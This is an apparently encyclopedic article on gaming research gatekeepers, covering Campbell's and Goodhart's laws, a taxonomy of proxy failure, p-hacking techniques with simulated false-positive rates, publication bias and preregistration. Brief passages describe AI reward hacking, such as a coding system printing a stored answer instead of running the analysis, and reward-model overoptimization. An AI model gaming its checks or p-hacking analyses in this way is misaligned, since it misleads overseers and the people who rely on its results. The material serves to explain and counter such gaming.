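# Optimizing against peer review, regulators and statistical tests in research

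## Research gatekeepers and Campbell's law

A research gatekeeper is a person, institution or procedure that determines whether a piece of research is accepted. Examples include journal referees, drug regulators, the significance tests that sort experimental findings, the benchmarks that rank machine-learning systems and the programs that check mathematical proofs. Qualities such as a finding's truth or a drug's effectiveness can rarely be observed directly, so gatekeepers rely on something that usually accompanies them. Researchers can therefore put effort into passing the check rather than into being right. In the 1970s, a social psychologist and an economist each described the general problem, in observations now called Campbell's law and Goodhart's law respectively.

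### One study and its gatekeepers

In an invented study, a university team gives 120 migraine patients a drug and another 120 a placebo, and asks all of them to keep a headache diary for three months. The drug group ends up with one fewer headache day a month than the placebo group.

The team first runs a significance test on the diary counts. The test yields a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the drug did nothing. By convention a p-value under 0.05 counts as a finding, and the team gets 0.04. A journal editor then reads the abstract and covering letter and decides whether to send the paper out for review. Two or three reviewers, specialists in the field who usually work unpaid, read the manuscript and recommend for or against publication.

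The team has also written a program that predicts from brain scans which patients will respond. They enter it on a public benchmark, which scores every competing program on the same fixed set of scans with known outcomes. A statistician in the group has a theorem about the analysis method and writes the proof in a formal language so that a computer can check each step. If a company wants to sell the drug for migraine, it has to submit the trial, probably with others, to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration.

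| Gatekeeper | What the verdict rests on | What the gatekeeper is there to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Significance test | One p-value from one analysis | A difference that chance did not produce |
| Journal editor | Abstract and covering letter | Work that matters to the field |
| Peer reviewers | The manuscript | Sound methods and a true conclusion |
| Benchmark | A score on a fixed set of scans | Good predictions for new patients |
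| Proof checker | Whether each formal step follows | A correct proof of the theorem the team had in mind |
| Drug regulator | Trial results on chosen outcomes | A drug that does its future users more good than harm |

The right-hand column lists targets, which are what the gatekeepers are there to secure. The middle column lists proxies, which are what they observe and judge instead. The gap between the two varies a great deal. It is tiny for the proof checker, provided the formal statement means what people take it to mean, but wide for the reviewers, because a manuscript is the authors' own account of what they did.

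Now suppose the first analysis had given a p-value of 0.09. The team reran it without the patients who had missed a visit, then again counting only severe headaches, and reported the version that gave 0.04. The verdict has changed, but the drug is no better and the evidence for it is no stronger. This is gaming, which means raising the chance of a favourable verdict by means that do not improve the target.

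The gap between proxy and target does more damage under stronger optimization pressure, meaning stronger selection for a favourable verdict. The pressure can come from one team searching through its own data, or from selection among many teams, none of which does anything wrong. If twenty teams each run one honest test of a useless drug, on average one will get a p-value under 0.05, and if journals print only that result, readers are about as badly misled as if a single team had tried twenty times. The essay *Optimization Amplifies* argues more generally that a slight change in what one optimizes for may hardly alter the result of a weak search but can drastically alter the result of a strong one. A threshold that works tolerably when people analyse their data once may therefore be nearly worthless when they analyse it a thousand times.

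### Campbell's law

The American social psychologist Donald Campbell wanted to know how to tell whether government programmes do any good. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, first presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974, Campbell (1976) proposed two "pessimistic laws". The first is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that such use makes the indicator more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Later writers treat the two as a single law. Campbell claimed them only for the United States and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

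Campbell drew on Jerome Skolnick's fieldwork for an example from policing. Some police departments came under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. An officer could raise it by not recording a complaint until the case was solved, and this was hard to catch because no independent record of complaints existed. Plea bargaining, in which prosecutor and prisoner agree on a charge to which the prisoner will plead guilty, made things worse, because it corrupted the administration of justice as well as the statistics. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to old unsolved burglaries, which improved the clearance rate. The more burglaries he confessed to, the better he did. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

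His other main case is a school experiment in Texarkana. Private contractors taught children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on how much each pupil's achievement test score rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. When this came out, they replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, so they had fulfilled the contract. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers taught normally, aiming for general competence. Once the score becomes the goal of teaching, it stops being informative and the teaching gets worse.

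Soviet planners tried several indicators, and each caused problems. Monetary value, total weight and number of items had each been a useful summary of a factory's output before becoming an official goal. Factories judged by value stuck to one product to avoid losing time retooling, while nail factories made the largest nails when judged by weight and the smallest when judged by number. Campbell leaned towards using several imperfect indicators at once, though he noted that an earlier critic of performance measures doubted this would help. He had more hope for scrutiny by outsiders. An outside evaluator had exposed the Texarkana contractors, and the Seattle teachers' union monitored a later experiment of the same kind.

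The paper's closest thing to a controlled comparison is between vote counts and the census in Chicago. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few, yet people distrusted the votes and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right to. His explanation was that votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. The comparison is suggestive at best, because votes and census returns differ in plenty of other ways. It does fit Campbell's law, which ties corruption to how much a number affects decisions and so suggests that trouble is likely even where safeguards are strong.

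### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart came to his version of the law through monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to fight inflation by setting targets for the growth of the money supply. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country picked the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income in cash terms. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 would account for some of that, but Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) being struck that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had chosen as its target.

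Goodhart stated the law in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to it. He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". He meant it more or less as a joke, and *Goodhart's law* contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a deeper argument by the economist Robert Lucas that people change their behaviour when the policy governing them changes. In finance, as McIntyre (2000) notes, banks can invent new kinds of asset. Money that moves into an asset outside the official measure no longer counts towards the target, though it is still in the economy.

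The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about audit in British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry from FORRT, a network that teaches open research practices, infers that people will probably abuse the metrics that universities and funders use to evaluate science.

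According to Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Campbell and Goodhart noticed the problem independently, Campbell first. Goodhart's law describes a loss of information, in which a measure no longer tracks what it used to track. Campbell's law includes that loss and adds damage to the thing being measured. If p-values in some field no longer separate true findings from false ones, the field has Goodhart's problem. If its researchers have also dropped slow, difficult questions because small, quick studies produce more p-values under 0.05, it has Campbell's as well. A stricter test might fix the first problem but would do little for the second, because the difficult studies would still be missing.

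Goodhart's entry also includes a point that the popular version tends to omit. Authorities that have set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. Research gatekeepers have interests of their own too, and a journal that favors striking results has little reason to check closely how its authors got them.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on Scott Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* and describes four mechanisms covered by Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who has a true goal, G, but can see only a metric, M, and accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. A journal that publishes results with p-values under 0.05 is a regulator in this sense.

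**Regressional.** Let M equal G plus random noise. Whatever scores highest on M tends to have both a high G and lucky noise, so its G tends to be lower than its score. Say a company runs small, honest trials of thirty drugs and goes ahead with the one that showed the largest benefit. That drug is probably one of the better ones, but it probably also got lucky, and the next trial will probably show a smaller benefit. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric, but it is the mildest of the four. The top scorer is still the best bet, and someone who knows how noisy the trials were can lower the estimate to account for it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, recommends using Bayes' rule to do this.

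*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to the taxonomy, doubts that this category belongs under Goodhart's law, since the law was supposed to be about things going unexpectedly wrong and this is just the ordinary error of an imperfect measure. That seems a fair objection to the name. The category is still useful for research, because this error inflates published effects even when nobody has misbehaved, and one has to allow for that inflation before accusing anyone of gaming.

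In **extremal** failure, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Chemists who screen large collections of compounds for a possible drug often use a test in which an active compound makes the sample glow. Among ordinary compounds, a brighter sample usually means a more active compound. But some compounds glow by themselves, and a chemist who takes only the brightest samples out of a hundred thousand may collect mostly those. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal failure harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the search scales up. *Goodhart Taxonomy* classes as extremal many cases of overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data very well and new data badly. How badly the proxy fails at the top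 of the range depends on how often it makes very large errors, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses mathematically.

**Causal Goodhart** can occur when a proxy and its target share a common cause and someone changes only the proxy. Suppose that careful research teams are more likely than careless ones to publish their raw data. A journal notices that papers with open data hold up better and makes open data compulsory. Every paper now comes with open data, but the careless teams are no more careful, except for those that fear inspection. *Goodhart Taxonomy* offers a way to recognise this kind of failure, which disappears if the journal selects papers that already have open data instead of making authors add it. Something similar can happen with AI systems. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training AI systems against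 a learned score, describes a scoring model that has learned to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Training against that score then produces longer answers that are no better.

In the remaining, **adversarial** case, someone else with different goals knows the metric. Sometimes the regulator creates the motive to game it. For example, if a university promotes researchers by counting their papers, they will split one study into three. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

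"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" places Campbell's law among the cases where the agent had its own goals from the start. In its model, the regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus some other quality, X. The agent knows this and selects for situations in which both X and its own goal are high. In research, X could be polish, such as good figures, a clear story and professional writing. A company could pay for polish on the studies that favour its drug and leave the unfavourable ones unpolished. A journal that picks the most impressive manuscripts would then publish mostly favourable studies. This could happen even if every published study were accurate and the company never approached the editor.

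Real cases usually mix these mechanisms. The distinction matters mostly for choosing a remedy, since shrinking an estimate corrects for luck but does nothing to stop a company from tailoring its submission to the journal's criteria.

### Gaming, error, fraud and preparation

Plenty of things besides gaming can produce an undeserved verdict, and plenty of effort aimed at a gatekeeper is harmless.

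An honest error is one the researcher would have made regardless of the verdict. If the migraine team's software counts a blank diary page as a day without headache, the mistake may make the drug look better or worse, and nobody chose it for its effect. The borderline case is a team that looks for bugs only when the result disappoints. The bugs it fixes are real, but it stops looking as soon as the p-value is small enough, so the remaining errors disproportionately favour the result the team wants. This counts as gaming even if nobody on the team is aware of it, because the definition above concerns the means and not the state of mind.

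Fraud involves a false statement about what was done or observed, such as diaries from patients who never existed, while gaming can leave every printed sentence true. Some cases fall in between. Suppose a team excludes eight patients who broke the trial's rules, keeps six others who broke the same rules but did well on the drug, and reports that it excluded patients for rule violations. Whether this is fraud depends on how much a reader is entitled to infer from that report. Campbell's paper mentions rumours that school staff did something comparable by giving the test at the start of the year in a way that kept scores low, so that real scores at the end would show a large gain.

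Legitimate preparation earns a better verdict by improving the quality being judged, or at least by making it easier to see. A clearer methods section makes a paper more likely to pass review and also helps reviewers find its mistakes. Practice for a test is harder to classify. Teaching Texarkana pupils the actual test items was plainly gaming, but Campbell reports that people were still debating whether contractors might coach pupils on similar items from other tests. Such coaching teaches a mix of arithmetic and the habits of test writers. Similarly, a research team that studies a medical benchmark's published examples before building its program may learn about the medical problem or only about the benchmark. The only way to find out which is to try the program on patients from somewhere else.

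The corresponding term for AI systems is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a coding system rewarded for making the migraine analysis run faster may store the final answer in a file and print that instead of running the analysis. The term applies whether or not the system meant to cheat, which is useful because intent is often hard to establish.

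### Adversarial and scientific tasks

An adversarial task is one whose success depends on defeating or influencing another mind that judges or resists, as in litigation, advertising and poker. In a scientific task, success depends on how things are, and those things do not respond to what the researcher wants. A molecule, for example, does not change its shape because a chemist has worked out how to measure it. *Norbert Wiener's Animal/Machine* quotes a 1950 passage in which Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, put the contrast in theological terms. He asked whether disorganization, the scientist's opponent, is a Manichaean devil, a contrary force opposed to order, or an Augustinian one, the mere absence of order. Nature is usually thought to present the Augustinian kind.

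The invented study contains tasks of both kinds. Whether the drug acts on the brain's blood vessels is a question about nature, but the reviewers' recommendation depends partly on the reviewers, who have tastes and can be flattered, bored or won over. Patients belong to both categories. They are part of what the team is studying, but a confident doctor may also persuade them that they feel better, which is why the study has a placebo group. Significance tests and proof checkers have no minds to influence, yet researchers can still game them by feeding in selected data or by proving a theorem slightly different from the advertised one. Gaming therefore requires only a gap between proxy and target, not an adversarial task.

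Whether science requires a contest with other minds matters for artificial intelligence because much of the worry about powerful AI systems concerns what they might do to people, such as deceiving them, manipulating them, or outmanoeuvring anyone who tries to correct them. A system trained to win negotiations would practise those skills. If science needs no such contest, a system trained to find battery materials would practise them much less, and its makers could check its proposals by building the battery. Science then looks like a comparatively safe use for systems that nobody would want involved in an election. The premise is open to dispute, and Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks that training an AI to do research of real consequence would be dangerous by default, according to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. An AI researcher in training also gets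 its score from human or automated graders. In 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set adversarial failure aside on the ground that the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their own scoring, and warned that its results might not carry over to models that could.

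## P-hacking and the significance test

### What a p-value is

The migraine team got a p-value of 0.04 for a difference of one headache day a month between its two groups. Luck alone could produce that difference, since one group may happen to contain more people who would have had fewer headaches over those three months anyway. One way to calculate the p-value is to have a computer randomly split all 240 headache diaries into two groups of 120, many thousands of times, and record the difference between the groups each time. If 4% of the splits give a difference of at least one day in either direction, the p-value is 0.04. Most researchers use a formula instead, which usually gives nearly the same answer.

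The p-value calculation assumes that the drug does nothing, so its result cannot be the probability that the drug does nothing. This mistake has appeared in print even under specialists' names. In *I didn't say that! Part 2*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) reported that a magazine article by him and Eric Loken on the misuse of p-values was published with the mistake in its second sentence, which defined the p-value as the probability that a result is really due to random variation. If a company tests 1,000 useless drugs, about 50 will have p-values under 0.05, all of them due to random variation.

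Researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When there is no real effect, 5% of honest studies still produce a significant result, which is a false positive. The threshold is supposed to guarantee this error rate, but the guarantee covers only a single test that the researcher chose without looking at the data.

### Repeated tries

Suppose a team tests a useless drug k times, and the tests are independent of one another. Each has a 0.95 chance of coming out non-significant, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one false positive is whatever remains:

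1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

If there is no real effect, a team that runs two independent tests at the 0.05 threshold has a 9.75% chance of getting at least one significant result. The chance rises to 23% with five tests and 40% with ten, and it passes 50% with 14. With 20 tests, the chance that none is significant is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one significant result.

Tests run on the same data are rarely independent. If the migraine team counts headache days and then headache hours, patients who did well by luck on the first count will mostly do well on the second, so the second test will usually give the same result as the first. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, note that two perfectly correlated outcomes are really one outcome, while two uncorrelated outcomes give two full tries. For cases in between, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock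 (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, use an "effective number" of tests between 1 and k, the number actually run.

In simulations by Stefan and Schönbrodt (*Big little lies*, 2023), a researcher with ten uncorrelated outcomes had a false-positive rate of roughly 40%, as the formula predicts. Simmons and his co-authors simulated a researcher who tests two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, and then their average, and found a rate of 9.5%. Three independent tests would have given 14.3%, so these three correlated tests produced about as many false positives as two independent ones.

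### The main techniques

P-hacking means trying several analyses or data choices and reporting one that reaches significance. Simmons and colleagues showed that it can produce a significant result even for an impossible effect, such as a song making people younger. In a real experiment, they randomly assigned undergraduates to listen to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental track. Based on their dates of birth, the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040).

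Every sentence in the short report of this experiment was true, but the report left a lot out. The researchers had tested 34 students, not 20, and dropped the ones who heard a third song. They had checked for significance after about every ten participants. They had also asked the students roughly ten other questions, including the square root of 100 and their father's age, and used father's age as a control variable. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

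They called the choices that made this possible researcher degrees of freedom, and simulated 15,000 experiments without any real effect to see how much some common ones contribute. Stefan and Schönbrodt later simulated twelve techniques at various strengths. A selection from both:

| Technique | What the simulated researcher did | False-positive rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optional stopping | Tested at 20 people per group, then added 10 per group if the result was not significant | 7.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
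| Optional stopping | Tested after every added person per group, from 10 up to 50 | 22.1% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Several outcomes | Tested two correlated outcomes and their average | 9.5% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Covariates | Tried the analysis with and without gender | 11.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Dropped conditions | Ran three conditions and reported any two or all three | 12.6% | Simmons and colleagues |
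| Exclusions | Tried twelve methods of removing outliers | almost 30% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Subgroups | Tested everyone, then each half of one two-way split | just over 10% | Stefan and Schönbrodt |
| Combination | Two outcomes, one extension of the sample, gender and dropped conditions | 60.7% | Simmons and colleagues |

Optional stopping means testing as the data come in and stopping once the result is significant. The p-value of a useless drug drifts up and down as patients are added, and a researcher who can choose when to stop will stop when it is low. Successive tests share most of their data, so each adds less to the chance of a false positive than an independent test would. But a researcher who could keep adding patients indefinitely would be certain to get a p-value below 0.05 eventually. It is unclear how common the practice is. Simmons and his co-authors cite a survey in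 which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop based on interim results, while Stefan and Schönbrodt give 15.6% for optional stopping, from what appears to be the published version of the same survey. The two figures probably come from differently worded questions.

A team can measure several outcomes, such as headache days, headache hours, pain and painkillers taken, and report only the one that reached significance. This takes almost no extra work once the patients are in the study, which may be why more than 60% of respondents in that survey admitted to it.

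Covariates are background variables such as age or gender. Adjusting for them is often good practice because it removes variation that has nothing to do with the drug. But the adjustment also shifts the estimate a little, depending on how the covariate happens to be distributed between the groups, so every optional covariate gives the researcher another chance at a significant result. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations, this mattered most when the covariates were related to the outcome.

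Researchers can p-hack by excluding outliers because the field has no agreed definition of one. In roughly 30 psychology articles that measured reaction times, Simmons and colleagues found cut-offs for a "too slow" response that ranged from one second to five. None of these is wrong, so a researcher can defend any of them after the fact. Splitting the sample into subgroups gives a researcher more chances at a false positive. Tests on the men and women in a trial are independent because they involve different people, and the researcher can go on to split the sample by age, then by severity, then by clinic.

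Larger samples rarely help, since a test adjusts for sample size and lets through 5% of null effects at any size. A stricter threshold helps, but less than one would expect. Lowering the threshold to a fifth of its usual value, from 0.05 to 0.01, only reduces the false positive rate for the combination in the last row to about a third, from 60.7% to 21.5%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would restore the 5% guarantee, but readers don't know that number when the flexibility is undisclosed.

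The famous 60.7% figure is easy to overstate. It describes someone who uses all four freedoms in every study, which Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) considers closer to fraud than to the "little bit" of p-hacking that people took from the original paper. Replication Index's *How Prevalent Is Dumb P-Hacking?* (2021) adds that fishing with covariates and peeking at the data don't seem very common in psychology, and that unreported small studies and multiple outcomes probably do more damage. This seems a fair correction about frequency, since the simulations show what the 0.05 threshold allows but don't measure how often people take advantage of it. Stefan and Schönbrodt make the same point about their own rates, which assume a person working by hand with limited patience and so may not apply to an AI agent searching through specifications.

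### Forking paths

A researcher can break the 5% guarantee while running only one analysis. Suppose equal numbers of men and women take a useless drug. The researcher plots the results, sees a larger difference among women, thinks of a good biological reason for it, and tests only the women. This is a single test, but it comes out significant whenever either of the two possible tests would have, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the researcher had run both and picked the better one.

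*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that researchers let the data shape their analysis much more often than they deliberately fish for a significant result. It writes a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices about exclusions, coding, controls and comparisons. Fishing means computing T for many values of φ and reporting the best result. On a forking path, the researcher computes T only once, but φ depends on the data, so the procedure is really T(y; φ(y)). With different data, the same researcher would have made different but equally reasonable choices.

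Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats do better at a maths problem about health care and Republicans at one about the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, because men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, because women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher also has to decide how to treat independents and where to divide a seven-point scale of party identification.

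Gelman and Loken discuss a similar real case, a study that linked men's upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, to their views on redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the key result was not significant on the full questionnaire used in Denmark. Two of the items correlated poorly with the rest, perhaps because they sounded odd to Americans, and the result became significant once the researchers dropped them. The researchers disclosed this and had a sensible reason, but it is unclear whether they would have looked for unreliable items if the full questionnaire had given a significant result.

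Gelman and Loken accept that it may seem unfair to criticize people for what they would have done with data they never had, which nobody can observe. They reply that a p-value is itself a statement about data that did not occur, so anyone who reports one has to be able to say what they would have done with other data. Having run only one analysis is therefore not a defence unless that analysis was fixed in advance. This seems right, but it only shows that the p-value is unreliable, and the finding may still be true.

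The distinction between fishing and forking matters because researchers who know they did not fish tend to conclude that warnings about p-hacking don't apply to them. New methods also add forks. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) compared real survey answers with AI-simulated ones under 66 configurations, and found that the correlation between the two sets of results ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 depending on the configuration.

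### Bunching past the threshold

If p-hacking is common, it should leave a trace in published results. Economists usually look for that trace in z-statistics. A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. A z of 1.96 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, and 1.65 to the looser threshold of 0.10 that economists also use. Both thresholds are conventions, so across thousands of honest tests about as many results should fall just below a threshold as just above it. A caliper test compares the two counts.

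In *Methods Matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes collected 21,740 test statistics from 684 articles in 25 leading economics journals. Their distribution has two humps, with a dip around 1.35 and the second hump between 1.65 and 2.5. The pattern depends heavily on the research method. Instrumental-variable studies use an outside factor that affects who gets a treatment but has no other influence on the outcome, and they require many debatable choices. In these studies, significant results within 10% of the 1.96 threshold outnumbered non-significant ones by 18%. The surplus was 25% in difference-in-differences studies, which compare changes over time in treated and untreated groups, while randomized trials had no surplus.

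By another calculation in the same paper, about 16% of the non-significant results expected from instrumental-variable studies appeared as significant instead, compared with 1.5% for randomized trials. Suspiciously many published values of the F-statistic were also just over 10, the threshold economists conventionally want it to exceed before they trust an instrument.

Rounding can make test statistics appear to bunch. An effect printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 gives a z of exactly 2, whatever the unrounded numbers were. To account for this, two critics, Kranz and Pütz, reran the analysis with a correction for rounding. They replicated the results, according to the reply by Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (*Methods Matter*, 2022).

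*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), however, found little consistent bunching in research on the pandemic's effect on pupils' learning. The median sample was 50,000, so many of the studies had p-values so close to zero that researchers did not need p-hacking to reach significance. A lack of bunching is also weak evidence that a field is free of p-hacking. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) proves that some forms of p-hacking and publication bias cannot be detected from the distribution of test statistics. Even clear bunching in a field does not identify which studies are responsible.

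### Missing null results

A null result is one that fails to reach significance. Briggs and colleagues measured how rare null results are in political science, using a language model to classify 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract. About 2% reported only null results.

To see how odd that is, one needs the power of a typical study, meaning the probability that its test detects an effect that really exists. Briggs and his co-authors take 25% from earlier work on their discipline, and generously assume that three-quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true. The share of tests that should come out significant is then

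0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20

and the other 80% should be null. A study with five independent tests would find nothing significant about a third of the time (0.8^5 = 0.33). To reconcile this with the 2%, the model needs a study with only null results to have less than a 4% chance of getting any of them into a published abstract. Depending on the assumptions, significant results come out at least ten times, and perhaps a hundred times, as likely to reach print as null ones.

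The exact ratio depends on guesses about statistical power and how often the tested hypotheses are true, which nobody can check directly, but the filter is very strong under all the reasonable values tried. Looking only at abstracts also exaggerates the problem a little, because some papers report their null results later in the text. It is unclear from the figures who does the filtering.

### Publication bias

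Journals may reject null results, and researchers who expect rejection may never write them up. The published studies are then unrepresentative of the completed ones, which is called publication bias. It creates a shortage of non-significant results and a relative surplus of significant ones, even if every published analysis is honest. P-hacking creates a similar pattern by turning non-significant results into significant ones instead of removing them.

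P-hacking affects how many false findings a field can produce. Replication Index's *Smart P-Hackers Have File-Drawers and Are Not Detected by Left-Skewed P-Curves* (2021) notes that honest studies of a non-existent effect yield about one significant result in 20, or one in 40 if the result has to go in the predicted direction. Filling a journal with false positives from honest studies alone would be very expensive. With p-hacking, researchers can get a significant result from most studies.

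In principle, the shape of the histogram could distinguish p-hacking from a filter that simply discards non-significant results. The filter thins out everything below 1.96 and leaves the curve above it unchanged, whereas p-hacking adds a lump just above 1.96. In practice both happen at once, so it is more informative to look at research before a journal selects it.

Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) examined manuscripts submitted to an economics journal. The submissions already showed significant bunching, so journal decisions cannot fully explain it. Editors were more likely to reject papers with marginally significant results without review, while reviewers tended to favour significant results. Overall, peer review hardly changed the distribution. "Methods Matter", an earlier paper, compared working papers with their published versions and also found no meaningful difference. Neither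 study rules out the possibility that researchers abandon null results before writing anything.

Detecting selective reporting within a study requires a record of what the researchers set out to do. An American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists keeps the original questionnaires, and Franco and co-authors compared these with the resulting publications. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) recount that about 40% of the studies failed to report all the experimental conditions and about 70% left out some of the outcomes. Some of those omissions will have been made to save space, but selective reporting within studies is clearly common, and it can happen without a journal rejecting anything.

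### Preregistration and Registered Reports

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan of the hypotheses and analyses before seeing the data. It fixes the analysis choices (φ in Gelman and Loken's notation) in advance, which deals with forking paths as well as fishing. It does little about publication bias, since a journal can still reject a preregistered null result.

In a Registered Report, authors submit their plan to a journal before collecting data. Reviewers criticize the plan, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided the authors follow the plan. Publication then doesn't depend on a small p-value, so neither the authors nor the journal has that reason to seek one.

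The most striking evidence for the format comes from Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, who compared published Registered Reports in psychology with standard psychology articles. According to Briggs and colleagues, 96% of the standard articles had significant results, against 44% of the Registered Reports. But authors chose which format to use, and some may have chosen a Registered Report because they expected a null result or wanted to test a claim they doubted. The 44% would then be low for reasons unrelated to p-hacking.

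It is hard to say how much of the gap self-selection explains, but it cannot easily make the 96% figure credible. By the formula used above for political science, a field whose articles each rested on one honest test could reach 96% only if practically all its hypotheses were true and its studies had power of about 96%. Psychology is far from meeting those conditions. The comparison is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the standard literature, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if every psychologist had to use the new format.

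Ordinary preregistration has less impressive results. In political science, 6.3% of preregistered articles had abstracts with only null results, compared with 1.7% of all statistical articles, but 93% of the preregistered articles still reported something significant. Brodeur, Cook and their co-authors studied 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials in economics. They found no sign that preregistration by itself reduced p-hacking or publication bias, but preregistered studies with a detailed analysis plan showed less of both around the 0.05 threshold.

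That makes sense because the main economics registry requires only basic information, and about half of the researchers who use it add an analysis plan. Readers who see a registration number may well assume the researchers registered more than they did. The study also warns, citing a variant of Goodhart's law, that detailed plans might stop helping if journals made them compulsory. As with open data in the previous section, the researchers who write detailed plans may be the ones who were already careful, and requiring plans may not make others careful.

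Researchers also have to follow their plans. Stefan and Schönbrodt cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which summarize medical evidence and start from a written protocol. Nearly 47% of the reviews had made major changes to their outcomes since the protocol, and 34% had made major changes to which participants they included. Some researchers write their preregistration after the study. Many more write vague ones, and a plan that specifies the regression but not how to handle outliers leaves researchers free to choose any outlier method.

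Changing a plan isn't gaming in itself, since a questionnaire may turn out to be broken or half the patients may move away. The reasonable response is to say what changed and show the result both ways. Simmons and colleagues based their proposal on this kind of disclosure. Authors would list every variable and condition, and report results with and without exclusions and covariates. They would not need a public plan, but they would have to decide in advance when to stop collecting data. Simmons and colleagues thought these rules would have made the Beatles study nearly impossible to publish.

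### When true effects are common

Some researchers think the alarm about p-hacking is exaggerated. In *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, Head, Holman and colleagues (2015) searched the scientific literature by computer and concluded that p-hacking is widespread, but that its effect is probably weak compared with the real effects under study. They doubt that it drastically alters the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. An article in *eLife* expresses a similar view in its title, *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*.

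The argument's main point is sound. P-hacking can only create a false positive where there is no effect to find, so its damage depends on how many of a field's hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses in studies with 80% power, and p-hacking raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 30%.

| True hypotheses out of 1,000 | False share of significant results at a 5% rate | False share at a 30% rate |
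|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.5% (10 of 650) | 9% (60 of 700) |
| 100 | 36% (45 of 125) | 77% (270 of 350) |

Most published results in the first field remain trustworthy despite p-hacking, but in the second, p-hacking turns a mostly correct literature into a mostly wrong one. The table slightly overstates the harm, because p-hacking also helps some true effects reach significance when an honest test would have missed them. Gelman and Loken agree that multiple comparisons would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and precise measurements. They criticize fields that have none of these.

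Low power weakens the objection. Under the earlier political-science assumptions (75% of hypotheses true, 25% power), the same rise in the false-positive rate increases the share of significant results that are false from 6% to 29%. Counting the true effects that p-hacking also helps make significant would lower the second figure. A result can also have the right direction but greatly overstate the size of the effect. Kvarven and co-authors compared meta-analyses of 15 psychological findings with large replications run across many laboratories. According to Brodeur, Cook and their co-authors, the meta-analyses gave significantly larger effects in 12 of the 15 cases, and their effects were about three times as large on average. This is hard to reconcile with the reassurance about meta-analyses, although publication bias could explain much of the difference.

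The harm p-hacking does seems to depend on how selective journals are. In the simulations of *p-Hacking and Publication Bias Interact to Distort Meta-Analytic Effect Size Estimates*, it did comparatively little harm when publication bias was very low or very high, and more in between. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) reaches a partly similar result with a formal model, in which p-hacking makes the bias worse if selection is strong enough and becomes pointless once selection disappears. If the simulations are right, p-hacking could do more harm for a while in a field that starts from extreme publication bias and begins to accept some null results, even as the field's literature improves overall.

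## AI agents as data analysts

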